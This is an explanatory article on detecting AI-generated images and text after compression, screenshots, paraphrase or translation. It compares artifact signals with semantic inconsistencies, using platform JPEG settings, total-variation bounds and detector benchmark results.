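# Artifact and semantic signals for detecting AI-generated content after laundering

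## What are artifact signals, semantic signals and laundering?

Detecting AI-generated content means deciding whether a generative model or a person made a text, image, recording or video, usually from the item alone. There are two broad kinds of evidence. One is the statistical regularities that generation leaves in the pixels or words, whatever the content. The other is faults and habits in the content itself, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or a quote from an expert who does not exist. By the time anyone checks an item, a platform has usually compressed it, or someone has taken a screenshot of it, reworded it or translated it. This processing weakens the statistical evidence. People often assume that it leaves the evidence in the content intact, but that has to be tested, and the answer may differ for each medium.

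On July 7, 2026, an account on X posted a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. Payne (2026), in the Lead Stories fact check *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, listed four visible signs of generation: tubes and wires that blend together without connecting to anything, distorted machines in the background, smooth, plastic-looking skin and fabric, and an indistinct hand in the foreground. A checking tool also found a watermark called SynthID. Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, describe such watermarks as imperceptible embedded signals. Watermarks and provenance metadata, which records a file's origin and edits, are added on purpose. The comparison here covers only evidence that nobody added on purpose.

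The picture spread as screenshots on Reddit and X, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Each screenshot or upload alters the file. When Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, uploaded test images to X, the platform shrank those wider than 1,200 pixels and saved them at a JPEG quality factor of 87, on a scale from 1 to 100 where lower values discard more fine detail. A screenshot then resamples the picture to fit the reader's display, and a repost compresses it again. The tubes still connect to nothing after these changes. But at least two of Payne's four signs, the smooth skin and the vague hand, become weaker evidence with every repost, because heavy compression also smooths skin and blurs hands in genuine photographs.

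In May 2025, Wired published a feature under the byline Margaux Blanchard about couples who held their weddings inside the game Minecraft. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, reported that the interviewees did not seem to match any real people, including one who was supposedly an ordained officiant in Chicago specialising in online ceremonies. According to Wired's own account, quoted by Roush (2025) on Talking Biz News, an editor had run the copy through two AI-detection tools, and both rated it as probably human. Wired concluded that the story was an AI fabrication based on its details and further correspondence from the writer.

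Suppose somebody now puts that feature through a paraphrasing tool, or translates it into Spanish and back. Many of the word choices change, and so does any statistical evidence they held, but the officiant still doesn't exist. The same thing can happen when nobody is trying to hide anything. Mashable and Fast Company followed up the Wired story, and follow-ups routinely restate a story's claims in new words.

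### Three kinds of signal

An artifact signal is a statistical trace that the generating process leaves regardless of the content's meaning. Many image generators enlarge a smaller grid of numbers into a picture, and this step can leave regularly spaced peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, which breaks the image down into patterns from coarse to fine. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, note that researchers call such traces "low-level" because they come from the process and not from what the image shows.

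In text, the best-known artifact signal is predictability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and tends to pick tokens that it rates as likely. A detector can run a finished text through a reference language model and record where each token ranked among that model's candidates for the next token. *AEyeDE* (2026) explains that the tool GLTR uses these ranks, along with each token's probability and the model's uncertainty at that point. A low average rank means that the writer kept choosing the reference model's top candidates, which suggests that a machine wrote the text.

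A semantic inconsistency is a fault in what an item says or shows, such as the loose tubes in the McConnell picture or the officiant in the Wired feature. Anyone who looks closely at the picture can find the tubes, but nothing in the article's sentences is wrong on its face, and the fault appears only when somebody looks for the officiant. Even then, they learn only that the story is false. Human reporters have invented sources too, so it takes more evidence to show that a machine fabricated the story. Images pose a different problem. Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Don't Guess, Escalate* that newer generators can produce visually flawless pictures, which leave no such fault to find.

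A content-choice signal is a tendency in the content a generator produces that isn't an error in any single work. On the project page *human detectors*, a reader explains how they recognized an AI-generated news feature about delivering turkeys by plane to remote Alaskans. A human journalist could have written any of the lines, and the quotations seemed realistic, but the article kept surrounding them with needless narration (a speaker shrugs, then laughs) and became sentimental.

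Image researchers mostly treat this signal as a nuisance. If the fakes in a test collection come from prompts unrelated to the real photographs, a detector can score well by sorting images by subject. To prevent that, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, wrote each prompt from a description of a particular real photograph. They also filtered the images so that neither the real nor the generated ones would be systematically sharper or more attractive. Nobody does this matching outside a laboratory, so habits of subject or style remain available as evidence, though they are more informative about a large set of images than about a single one.

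### Two senses of "semantic"

Researchers use "semantic" in two senses, and the comparison between artifact and semantic signals depends on keeping those senses apart. In the plain sense, it refers to meaning. Boato and colleagues use it this way when they list inconsistent lighting and wrong geometry as semantic-level faults.

The other sense of "semantic" applies to pretrained-encoder detectors. These start from a large general-purpose vision model, such as CLIP or DINOv3, which converts an image into a long list of numbers called features. The developer leaves that model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top, often a single linear layer that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Dell'Anna and colleagues say that such detectors exploit "high-level semantic features", while other detectors use low-level features. Boato and colleagues use both senses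 in the same article, where they also suggest that CLIP's training yields "more semantic" representations.

The label is understandable, because CLIP's features carry a great deal of information about what a picture shows. But they also carry other information, and training gives weight to whichever features separate real images from generated ones. A classifier built on CLIP features can therefore identify the McConnell picture correctly without using the tubes. Cozzolino and colleagues conclude that this is roughly what happens, and that these detectors respond to statistical discrepancies unrelated to the meaning of the image. If so, a CLIP-based detector's success on compressed pictures is evidence that some artifact signals survive compression, but not evidence about mistakes of meaning.

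### Kinds of laundering

Laundering is any processing that keeps what content says or shows while weakening the evidence of how it was made, whether or not anyone intends to hide its origin. The main operations are these:

- Recompression and resizing: a platform or an editing program decodes a file, often shrinks it, and encodes it again with loss.
- Re-digitization: someone prints, displays or projects an image and then scans or photographs it. A screenshot is a milder relative, with no camera involved.
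- A pass through a generator's autoencoder, the pair of networks with which many image generators squeeze a picture into a compact code and rebuild it. The copy looks nearly the same as the original.
- Paraphrase, by a person or by a language model.
- Translation, including round-trip translation, which takes a text into another language and back.
- Re-encoding of speech and video, as when a phone network squeezes a voice into a narrow band or a video site compresses a clip for streaming.

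Some authors use "laundering" only for passing an image through an autoencoder. *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (2024) uses the word this way and describes the reverse of the usual danger: real images can be mistaken for synthetic ones. An autoencoder leaves traces in any image it rebuilds, so a viewer may dismiss a genuine photograph of real harm as a fake. The size of the effect depends on the detector. When Cozzolino and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, the share that their DINOv3-based detector wrongly flagged rose only from 2.1% to 4.5%.

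Most laundering is not meant to deceive. Platforms compress uploads to save storage and bandwidth, people take screenshots because it is the quickest way to share something, and news agencies translate text as part of their work. Gushchin and colleagues write that images in the wild are "almost never bit-exact generator output". Genuine photographs go through the same platforms, so they are almost always altered too. In the *REALIS* experiments, processing hurt detectors largely by making them flag real images as fake.

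Processing can even create mistakes of meaning. On July 12, 2026, Mitch McConnell's office released a real photograph that included a newspaper. A "close-up" of the page with garbled print soon circulated as supposed proof that the photograph was fake. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear In Mitch McConnell's Proof Of Life Photo*, found that an AI tool had garbled the text. Enlarging the original only makes the text bigger and blurrier. This goes beyond laundering in the strict sense, because the tool changed what the picture showed, but a reader who sees only the close-up can't tell that it did.

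### From a score to a verdict

Detectors usually produce a score, which must be compared with a cut-off to reach a verdict. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) writes the score for an image *x* as *f*(*x*), which estimates the logarithm of the odds that the image is fake. By default, the detector calls the image fake when *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning that the estimated probability exceeds 0.5.

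Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given cut-off. The true positive rate is the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate. With a stricter cut-off, the detector wrongly flags fewer human-made items but misses more AI-generated ones.

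AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a detector's performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random AI-made item above a random human-made one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, it can stay high while a detector with a fixed cut-off fails badly. The invented counts below illustrate this for a detector that flags any image scoring above 0.6, when laundering lowers every score by 0.2.

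| Images | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 AI images, clean | 0 | 0 | 5 | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| 100 real photographs, clean | 0 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 AI images, laundered | 0 | 5 | 80 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 100 real photographs, laundered | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On clean files, the true positive rate is 95% and the false positive rate is 5%. After laundering, the true positive rate falls to 15%. The AUC stays at about 0.97, counting pairs in the same band as half, because the ranking of the images is unchanged. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would restore the original performance exactly. If laundering had raised the scores by 0.2 instead, the detector would have flagged 20 of the 100 real photographs.

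Detector scores do drift like this in practice. Yang and colleagues show that an older detector's scores for fakes from unfamiliar generators all shift towards "real", so the default cut-off misses many of them. If the shift is about the same for every fake, subtracting one constant from all the scores repairs most of the damage, and they estimate that constant from a small sample of the new material. Compression can instead shift the scores of real and generated images by different amounts, which can worsen the detector's ranking of images as well as misplace the cut-off. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), saving files in the WebP format raised one method's scores for real images by about one standard deviation but hardly changed its scores for generated ones.

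Detector operators seldom know what has happened to a given file, so they have to use a fixed threshold, a cut-off chosen on clean data and kept for laundered data. In text detection, fixed thresholds can be unreliable even without laundering. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight detectors so that each flagged at most 5% of human texts in one collection. With the same thresholds, false positive rates on another collection ranged from 3.87% to 30.20%. Untuned thresholds are even less reliable. In RAID benchmark figures reproduced in *Who Writes What* (2025), GLTR wrongly flags 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95.

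A high false positive rate may therefore mean that the signal is gone or only that the threshold is wrong. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) found both problems among detectors built on the same language model, RoBERTa. One detector still separated human from AI text well on unfamiliar material, so a better threshold could reduce its false positives. Another, trained on different data, had an AUC of only 0.806 on such material, and its many false positives came mainly from failing to separate human from AI text.

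Published accuracy figures can hide the difference, since some papers choose the threshold on the same data they report results for. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) says that it does this, and partly for that reason does not use accuracy as its main measure. *AEyeDE* chooses its thresholds on separate validation data, then fixes them, and reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten texts, also argues for calibrating once and keeping the threshold fixed. It adds that the validation data should include human writing that someone has since revised, if the detector is likely to be used on such writing.

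## Why might meaning survive when traces do not?

The best-known argument for semantic signals comes from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which launched its Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) programme in 2019. The launch announcement, *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019), says that statistical techniques have exposed some manipulated media but are not enough on their own against fast-improving generators.

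*SemaFor*, DARPA's own page on the programme, argues that statistical fingerprints are easy to defeat, often with only a little more data, computing power or work on the algorithm. Errors of meaning are harder to avoid, because generators learn from data alone and are prone to them. The page gives the example of mismatched earrings on a face made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator. A forger would have to get "every semantic detail correct", because a defender needs to find only one inconsistency, or very few.

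*Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (Turek, 2019), a presentation for prospective contractors, illustrates the idea with an invented news story. The text describes a violent group that gathered outside the US Capitol on a rainy spring day to protest against cuts in Social Security. In the accompanying recording, a speaker thanks a cheering crowd for coming out on "this beautiful spring day". Each part might pass inspection alone, but they contradict each other. Even if a platform compressed the recording heavily, the speaker's words would still contradict the text.

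Turek, who managed the programme, called existing detectors "fragile" and promised "highly robust" ones. The promised robustness was to many different manipulation algorithms, or ways of making a fake. It does not necessarily extend to changes made to the fake afterwards.

By March 2024 SemaFor was in its final phase. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) credits SemaFor and an earlier programme with hundreds of analysis tools and methods, and announces an open catalogue of them. It also announces AI FORCE, a public challenge to build models that can tell fully synthetic images from authentic ones, including authentic images edited without AI. A model could do well in this challenge without analysing what the images mean.

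### Three premises

Applied to laundering, the argument needs three premises:

1. Laundering preserves meaning.
2. Generators make mistakes of meaning, and do so more often than genuine items appear to contain them.
3. Detectors, human or automatic, can still read those mistakes in degraded content.

Evidence from any medium has to be judged against all three, because the argument fails if any one of them does. Laundering preserves meaning by definition, but real tools don't always preserve it. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) ran AI-written news text through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, which changed the removal of an appendix to the removal of "a large primary cancer".

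The premise about generators is true only as of a given date. In DARPA (2021), Turek said that it was "currently" very difficult for a generator to get all the semantics right. A GAN made the mistake with the earrings, and newer generators may make fewer like it. Whether a fault is still visible in degraded content depends on the fault. Heavy compression may blur a sixth finger into the other five but leave a long shadow pointing the wrong way.

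### What processing can and cannot remove

Imagine a list of every possible image, with two probabilities beside each: how often it turns up among real images, R(x), and how often among fakes, F(x). The total variation distance, TV, adds up the differences and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |R(x) − F(x)|

The distance between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no image can occur in both. Nobody can compute it for real photographs or real prose, but it limits how accurate any detector can be. Schnell (2026) derives this limit for text in *Who Wrote This?*. The best possible detector picks the source more likely to have produced the item, so it is wrong whenever the item came from the less likely one. A better algorithm can approach this error rate but can't go below it.

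TV is also the largest amount by which any detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) rests its whole analysis on that one inequality. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so it equals (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate)/2. The best achievable balanced accuracy is therefore

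(1 + TV)/2,

which runs from 0.5, a coin toss, to 1.

Now suppose that real and fake images all pass through the same processing, such as a platform's resizing and compression. A result known as the data processing inequality says that this cannot raise TV. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Provenance*, give a short proof. Write K(y|x) for the probability that the processing turns image x into image y. After processing, the difference between the two classes at y is

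Σ K(y|x) (R(x) − F(x)),

summed over all x. If an image more common among fakes and an image more common among real photographs both turn into the same y, their differences partly cancel. Nothing offsets that loss, because the probabilities K(y|x) for any one x add up to exactly 1. Rounding pixel values, for instance, merges many originals into one result. The inequality limits only the best possible detector. As Gao and colleagues note, a working detector can still improve after preprocessing, even though the preprocessing adds no information.

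The same inequality applies to semantic signals, because working out what an image shows is itself a kind of processing. A detector that uses only the meaning therefore cannot beat the best detector that uses everything. But if laundering leaves the meaning of every item intact and readable, it cannot reduce TV below the separation that meaning alone provides.

A toy example from Gao and colleagues shows such a floor. Human authors choose a program that draws an all-black video clip three quarters of the time and one that draws an all-white clip the rest of the time. For language models, the proportions are reversed. The same software renders both programs, so a black clip by a human is identical to a black clip by a model. The total variation distance (TV) between the human and model clips is 0.5, and a detector that labels black clips "human" and white clips "AI" is right 75% of the time.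 The signal comes entirely from the choice of content, without any artifacts or errors, and it survives any compression that keeps black distinct from white.

The data processing inequality applies only when both classes are processed in the same way, and in practice they may not be. Suppose a researcher has real and fake pictures that nobody could tell apart, and takes screenshots of only the fakes. A detector that recognizes screenshots will score perfectly on this test, but in use it will label every screenshot of a real photograph as fake. A fair test therefore launders both classes in the same way. Processing only one class can raise TV, as in this example, but it can also lower it. People who paraphrase text to evade a detector paraphrase only the AI text, which may bring it closer to human writing or may add the paraphraser's own habits as a new cue.

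### A robust cue can still be a weak one

Suppose an artifact cue separates real images from fakes almost perfectly before laundering, with a TV of 0.95, and laundering cuts this to 0.20. Suppose also that a visible fault, such as a hand with six fingers, appears in 15% of fakes and seems to appear in 1% of real images, and that laundering does not affect it. Its TV is 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14. These numbers are invented, but the accuracies follow from the formula above.

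| Cue | TV, clean | Best balanced accuracy, clean | TV, laundered | Best balanced accuracy, laundered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artifact | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Visible fault | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The artifact cue loses nearly four fifths of its TV and the visible fault loses none, but the fault is still the weaker cue because 85% of the fakes don't have it. A semantic detector whose accuracy stays flat under compression may still be barely better than guessing.

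Balanced accuracy isn't always the right measure, though. At a false positive rate of 1%, the fault catches 15% of fakes. The laundered artifact cue could catch at most 21%, and probably far fewer. If its scores for real and fake images form two bell curves of equal width, it catches about 3%. A low false positive rate matters most where fakes are rare. In Schnell's example, 1% of essays are AI-generated, and the detector has a 95% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate. Only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-generated.

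If the two invented cues are applied to 10,000 images, 100 of them fake, the visible fault flags 15 fakes and 99 real images, so 13% of its flags are correct. The laundered artifact cue, at the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy, flags 60 fakes and 3,960 real images, so 1.5% of its flags are correct. An operator who needs to keep false accusations low might well prefer the visible fault.

DARPA planned to use a "comprehensive suite" of inconsistency detectors rather than rely on a single fault. Such a suite could catch most fakes even if each fault is uncommon. If ten faults occur independently, each in 15% of fakes and 1% of real images, then 80% of fakes contain at least one. But so do almost 10% of real images, since they are checked for the same ten faults. These rates happen to nearly match Turek's target for SemaFor's first phase, which was 80% detection with 10% false alarms.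 The target for the last phase, 90% detection with 5% false alarms, requires a TV of at least 0.85.

The calculation assumes that faults are independent, but they may not be. A generator that draws bad hands may also draw bad text, in which case ten checks provide less information than ten independent ones would. Laundering can also create apparent faults in real images and hide true ones in fakes. If each fault were visible in 10% of laundered fakes and 5% of laundered real images, ten independent checks would together flag 65% of the fakes and 40% of the real images.

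### One item or many

For text, Sadasivan and colleagues used TV to argue that detection will get steadily harder. No detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate plus TV. Plotting one rate against the other for every cut-off gives the curve whose area is the AUC, and the limit puts a triangular corner of the plot out of reach. The triangle has two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and what remains is

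AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

A total variation distance (TV) of 0.20 between the distributions of human and AI text limits a detector's AUC to 0.68. Catching 90% of AI text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem is sound, but the pessimism comes from a further assumption, that better language models lower TV. Sadasivan and colleagues supported it with small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences, where they could compute TV exactly, and with four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For GPT-2, they made the estimate feasible by replacing every token with one of five symbols, and the estimated distance fell as the model grew. But replacing tokens with symbols is also processing, which can lower TV but not raise it. The distance between symbol sequences is therefore a lower bound on the true distance, and a fall in that bound doesn't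 prove that the true distance fell. Schnell also objects that human writing has no single distribution. A schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently, so the TV between human writing and any given model depends on the kind of writer.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound applies to one sample at a time, and that a detector often has more, such as the many posts of a suspected bot account. With *n* independent samples from the same source, TV between the two possible sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows, unless the original distributions are identical. They put the number of samples needed in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the single-sample value, so halving TV quadruples the number needed.

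In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.73 when it saw one text and 0.97 when it saw two from the same source. Paraphrasing cut another detector's performance by about 15%, but longer texts remained easier to classify than short ones. The sentences of an article are not fully independent, since they share a topic and a style, and Chakraborty and colleagues find that the number of samples needed rises with dependence.

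Schnell points out that the two results are compatible. The bound describes what happens as the distributions move closer together, and the reply describes how much evidence is needed to exploit the remaining gap. Laundering therefore increases the amount of material a detector needs, but makes detection impossible only if it closes the gap completely.

*Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) recommends joining short posts by the same author, even if they don't form a coherent text. The same approach helps with semantic cues. If ten fake pictures from one account each have a 15% chance of showing a visible fault, the chance of finding at least one fault is 80%, the same as for the ten checks on a single picture. But this pooling assumes that one source made everything in the set, and many accounts mix their owners' photographs with generated ones.

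## What does uploading an image to a platform remove?

How much evidence an upload removes depends on where in the image that evidence lies. Many of the traces researchers have studied are in fine detail, which compression discards first.

### Where the traces come from

A GAN turns a short list of random numbers into a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid. One way to double a grid is to put a zero after every value and let a learned filter fill the gaps. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) works out the effect for a single row. Take a row of N values x(n) with frequency spectrum X(k). Once the zeros are in, the row has 2N values, and its spectrum is

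Y(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πi·k·2n/2N) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πi·kn/N) = X(k).

Here k runs up to 2N − 1, but X repeats after N steps, so the new spectrum contains the old one twice. The second copy falls in the high frequencies and appears in the picture as a faint checkerboard. The filter is supposed to remove it. A filter that is too weak leaves part of the checkerboard, and one that is too strong blurs the picture, which also reveals that it was generated.

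*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) tested whether enlargement causes the artifacts by training the generator StyleGAN on bedroom photographs three times, each time with a different enlargement method, and comparing average spectra. Larger, smoother filters left weaker artifacts, as the explanation predicts.

Enlargement also correlates neighbouring pixels. If a generator doubles a grid's width and height by copying each value into a 2×2 block, the four pixels start out identical, and later layers may only partly separate them. Dell'Anna and colleagues explain that a detector called NPR (Neighboring Pixel Relationships) checks for the remaining similarity by taking differences between pixels inside 2×2 patches.

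Stable Diffusion and many other recent generators are latent diffusion models, which generate a compact code that a decoder expands into the full-size image. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) argues that all images from such a model share the decoder's fingerprint because they all pass through it. When a model repaints one region of a real photograph, the rest of the photograph also changes slightly. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that encoding and decoding the photograph without generating anything reproduced 97.3% of the change in the spectrum outside the repainted region, and the diffusion step added only 1.6%.

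They explain the change by what the code has no room for. The autoencoder shrinks the picture eightfold in each direction, and the random noise of a camera sensor doesn't fit. Training rewards the decoder for a small squared error, and the best guess for noise it cannot know is the average, which is close to zero. The variance of an image x given its code z splits into two parts:

Var(x) = Var(E[x|z]) + E[Var(x|z)].

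An ideal decoder of this kind reproduces the first part and drops the second, which is mostly fine-grained noise. Real autoencoders have other training goals, so this argument is only approximate, but measurements support it. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026), encoding and decoding real images removed about 0.2 dex of high-frequency power, which is more than a third. Changes to the code also produced 3.5 to 11 times less high-frequency response than matched changes made directly to the pixels.

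Generated images sometimes have too much fine detail rather than too little. In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that their decoded copies of photographs had more high-frequency energy than the originals, probably because JPEG compression had already stripped detail from the photographs and the decoder put some back. The direction of the difference therefore depends partly on how the real images were processed before the comparison. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also found both excesses and deficits among generated images, and proposes a narrower sign, an upturn at the very top of the spectrum.

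The fingerprint also varies from one autoencoder to another. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained on one autoencoder's output works well on generators that use that autoencoder but poorly on others. Cozzolino and colleagues also found coarser traces, at low and middle frequencies.

### An upload, step by step

Concern about platforms dates back to at least 2018, when Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues tested detectors on 36,302 images in *Detection of GAN-generated fake images over social networks*. Accuracy reached 95% on clean files but 89% on compressed ones, and only deep-learning detectors did that well after compression. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna and colleagues sent 60,000 real and generated images through each of three platforms and estimated each platform's settings from the returned images.

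| Platform | JPEG quality factor | Resizing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 61 to 92, depending on the image | Width capped at 720 pixels |
| X | 87 | Width capped at 1,200 pixels |
| Telegram | 85 | Height capped at 800 pixels |

X leaves images of up to 768×768 pixels untouched. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 produced images within that limit, and those were the only shared fakes that NPR detected as well after upload as before. Platforms change their processing often, so the figures may already be out of date.

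**Resizing** comes first. The finest pattern a picture 1,024 pixels wide can hold alternates from one pixel to the next, or 512 cycles across the picture. At Facebook's 720 pixels, the maximum is 360. A resizer that works properly removes everything finer, which is the top 30% of the horizontal spectrum, including any upturn at its end. A coarser trace can survive, but its spacing changes. A pattern that repeated every 8 pixels now repeats about every 5.6, so a detector tuned to the original spacing may miss it. Each new pixel also blends several old ones, which disturbs the relationships between neighboring pixels that NPR measures.

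The next step is **colour subsampling**. JPEG separates brightness from colour and stores colour at a lower resolution, because people see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness. A common setting keeps all four brightness values in each 2×2 block of pixels but only one value for each of the two colour channels. This reduces twelve numbers to six and averages away any trace in the finest colour detail.

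**The discrete cosine transform** then rewrites each 8×8 block of values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to a fine check. For a single row of eight values f(0) to f(7), the coefficients are

F(u) = c(u) Σ f(x) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16),

where c(0) = 1/√8 and c(u) = 1/2 for the other seven. JPEG applies this to the rows and then to the columns. Apart from tiny rounding errors, this step loses nothing, because the inverse transform recovers the block.

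**Quantization** does most of the damage. The encoder divides each coefficient F by a step Q, rounds to a whole number and stores the result. The decoder multiplies back:

F′ = Q · round(F/Q).

Steps are usually larger for fine patterns. If a fine-detail coefficient is 5 and its step is 14, then 5/14 is about 0.36, which rounds to 0, and the detail is lost. A coarse coefficient of 90 with a step of 7 gives about 12.86, which rounds to 13 and is restored as 13 × 7 = 91, so the coarse pattern barely changes.

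With a step of 14, every whole number from −6 to 6 becomes 0. If a generator left a 5 where a camera would have left a 0, both files now have a 0 at that point, and no later analysis can tell them apart there. Stronger traces can survive, but their strength is altered. For example, an 8 rounds up to one whole step and becomes 14.

The quality factor, q, sets the size of the steps. At settings of 50 and above, common JPEG software multiplies a standard table of steps by (200 − 2q)/100. The step for the finest brightness pattern is 99 in the standard table. If the platforms use that table, the step becomes about 26 at X's setting and about 77 at Facebook's lowest. A fine coefficient of 30 would stay nonzero on X but could be rounded to zero on Facebook.

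Sharing an image on X or Facebook changes little that a viewer would notice. The average squared difference between images before and after sharing was 9.3 on X and 17.6 on Facebook, or a typical change of about three or four brightness levels out of 255.

### The traces that compression adds

JPEG rounds each 8×8 block separately, which can leave small jumps at the block borders that form a regular grid. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fake or JPEG?* that processing can leave traces closely resembling those of diffusion models. Diffusion models trained on JPEG files also learn to reproduce JPEG's artifacts.

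Platforms process images differently enough to leave distinct signatures. *On the Impact of AI-based Compression* (Berthet, Galdi and Dugelay) describes a classifier that uses cosine coefficients and image noise to tell which site an image came from. On three collections, it correctly identified between 91% and 100% of the images from Facebook, Flickr and Twitter.

Detectors can wrongly rely on such signatures to judge authenticity. In many training collections, the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are lossless PNG files. Grommelt and colleagues suspected that detectors were learning this difference in format. To test this, they ran uncompressed photographs of real faces through a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney. They used real photographs because compressing fakes might also destroy the traces left by generation. The detector classified 80%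 of the photographs as real before compression, 95% after JPEG compression at quality 95, and 100% at quality 60, so it was treating compression damage as a sign of authenticity.

The same mismatch can make a detector look robust to compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found one whose AUC rose when images were saved at quality 50. The real images were already JPEG files, so compressing them again changed them less than the PNG fakes. Even after correction for format, the detector's AUC on images from BigGAN, an older generator with low-resolution output, rose from 0.879 to 0.979 as quality dropped from 95 to 50. The paper attributes this rise to how enlarged images react to compression.

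### When the codec is itself a neural network

JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, replaces JPEG's cosine transform with an autoencoder much like the one in a latent diffusion model. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) found that photographs compressed with JPEG AI have spectral peaks similar to those in synthetic images, though weaker.

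They then tested nine detectors, including variants, on real and generated images before and after compression, using a fixed cut-off of zero. The four below cover a range of designs. NPR uses the 2×2 differences described above. Corvi's is a conventional image network trained on latent diffusion fakes, with its first layer altered to keep fine detail. Ojha's is a pretrained-encoder detector built on CLIP. Wang's is another conventional network, trained on GAN images with blur and JPEG compression each applied at random half the time. The JPEG AI columns use the strongest compression tested, 0.12 bits per pixel, and the JPEG columns use a quality factor of 65.

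| Detector | False positives: original | JPEG AI | JPEG | True positives: original | JPEG AI | JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPR | 13% | 99% | 0% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Corvi | 0% | 97% | 11% | 54% | 98% | 67% |
| Ojha | 2% | 42% | 3% | 85% | 83% | 64% |
| Wang | 1% | 16% | 0% | 49% | 44% | 38% |

NPR shows the contrast between ordinary JPEG and JPEG AI most clearly, labeling every image real after the first and nearly every image fake after the second. Neither result helps distinguish real images from generated ones. Corvi's detector is an exception, because ordinary JPEG raises both its rates.

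Uncompressed colour takes 24 bits per pixel, so 0.12 bits per pixel is an extreme setting that makes the file 200 times smaller. At 1 bit per pixel, the false positive rates of Corvi's and Ojha's detectors are back to 0% and 4%, but NPR's is still 97%. Retraining partly helps. When Cannas and colleagues retrained another detector with JPEG AI versions of a fifth of its images, its false positive rate fell from 96% to 65% at the strongest compression. At 1 bit per pixel, it fell from 32% to 16%, close to its rate on the original files. However, the share of fakes the detector missed on the original files rose from 15% to 19% after retraining.

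### Looking for what quantization spares

Some researchers look for a part of the spectrum that compression changes less. Each wave pattern in a picture has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). *Detecting Compressed AI-Generated Images via Phase Spectrum Robustness*, a paper from CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, presents a detector based on the observation that phase stays stable under compression.

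The two worked coefficients show why this is plausible. A cosine coefficient is a real number, so its only counterpart to phase is its sign. Rounding changed 90 to 91, which kept the plus sign, and 5 to 0, which has no sign. Quantization therefore erases the sign, along with the amplitude, only when a coefficient rounds to zero. The coefficients that round to zero mostly represent the fine patterns in which upsampling leaves its marks.

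Stable information is useful only if it differs between real and generated images. *Dual Frequency Branch Framework with Reconstructed Sliding Windows Attention* (2025) combined the phase of generated images with the amplitude of real ones. Detectors generally classified these hybrids as fake and rated the reverse combination as more real, which suggests that phase carries more of the evidence than amplitude. But phase also carries most of an image's visible layout, so swapping it transfers content along with any artifacts.

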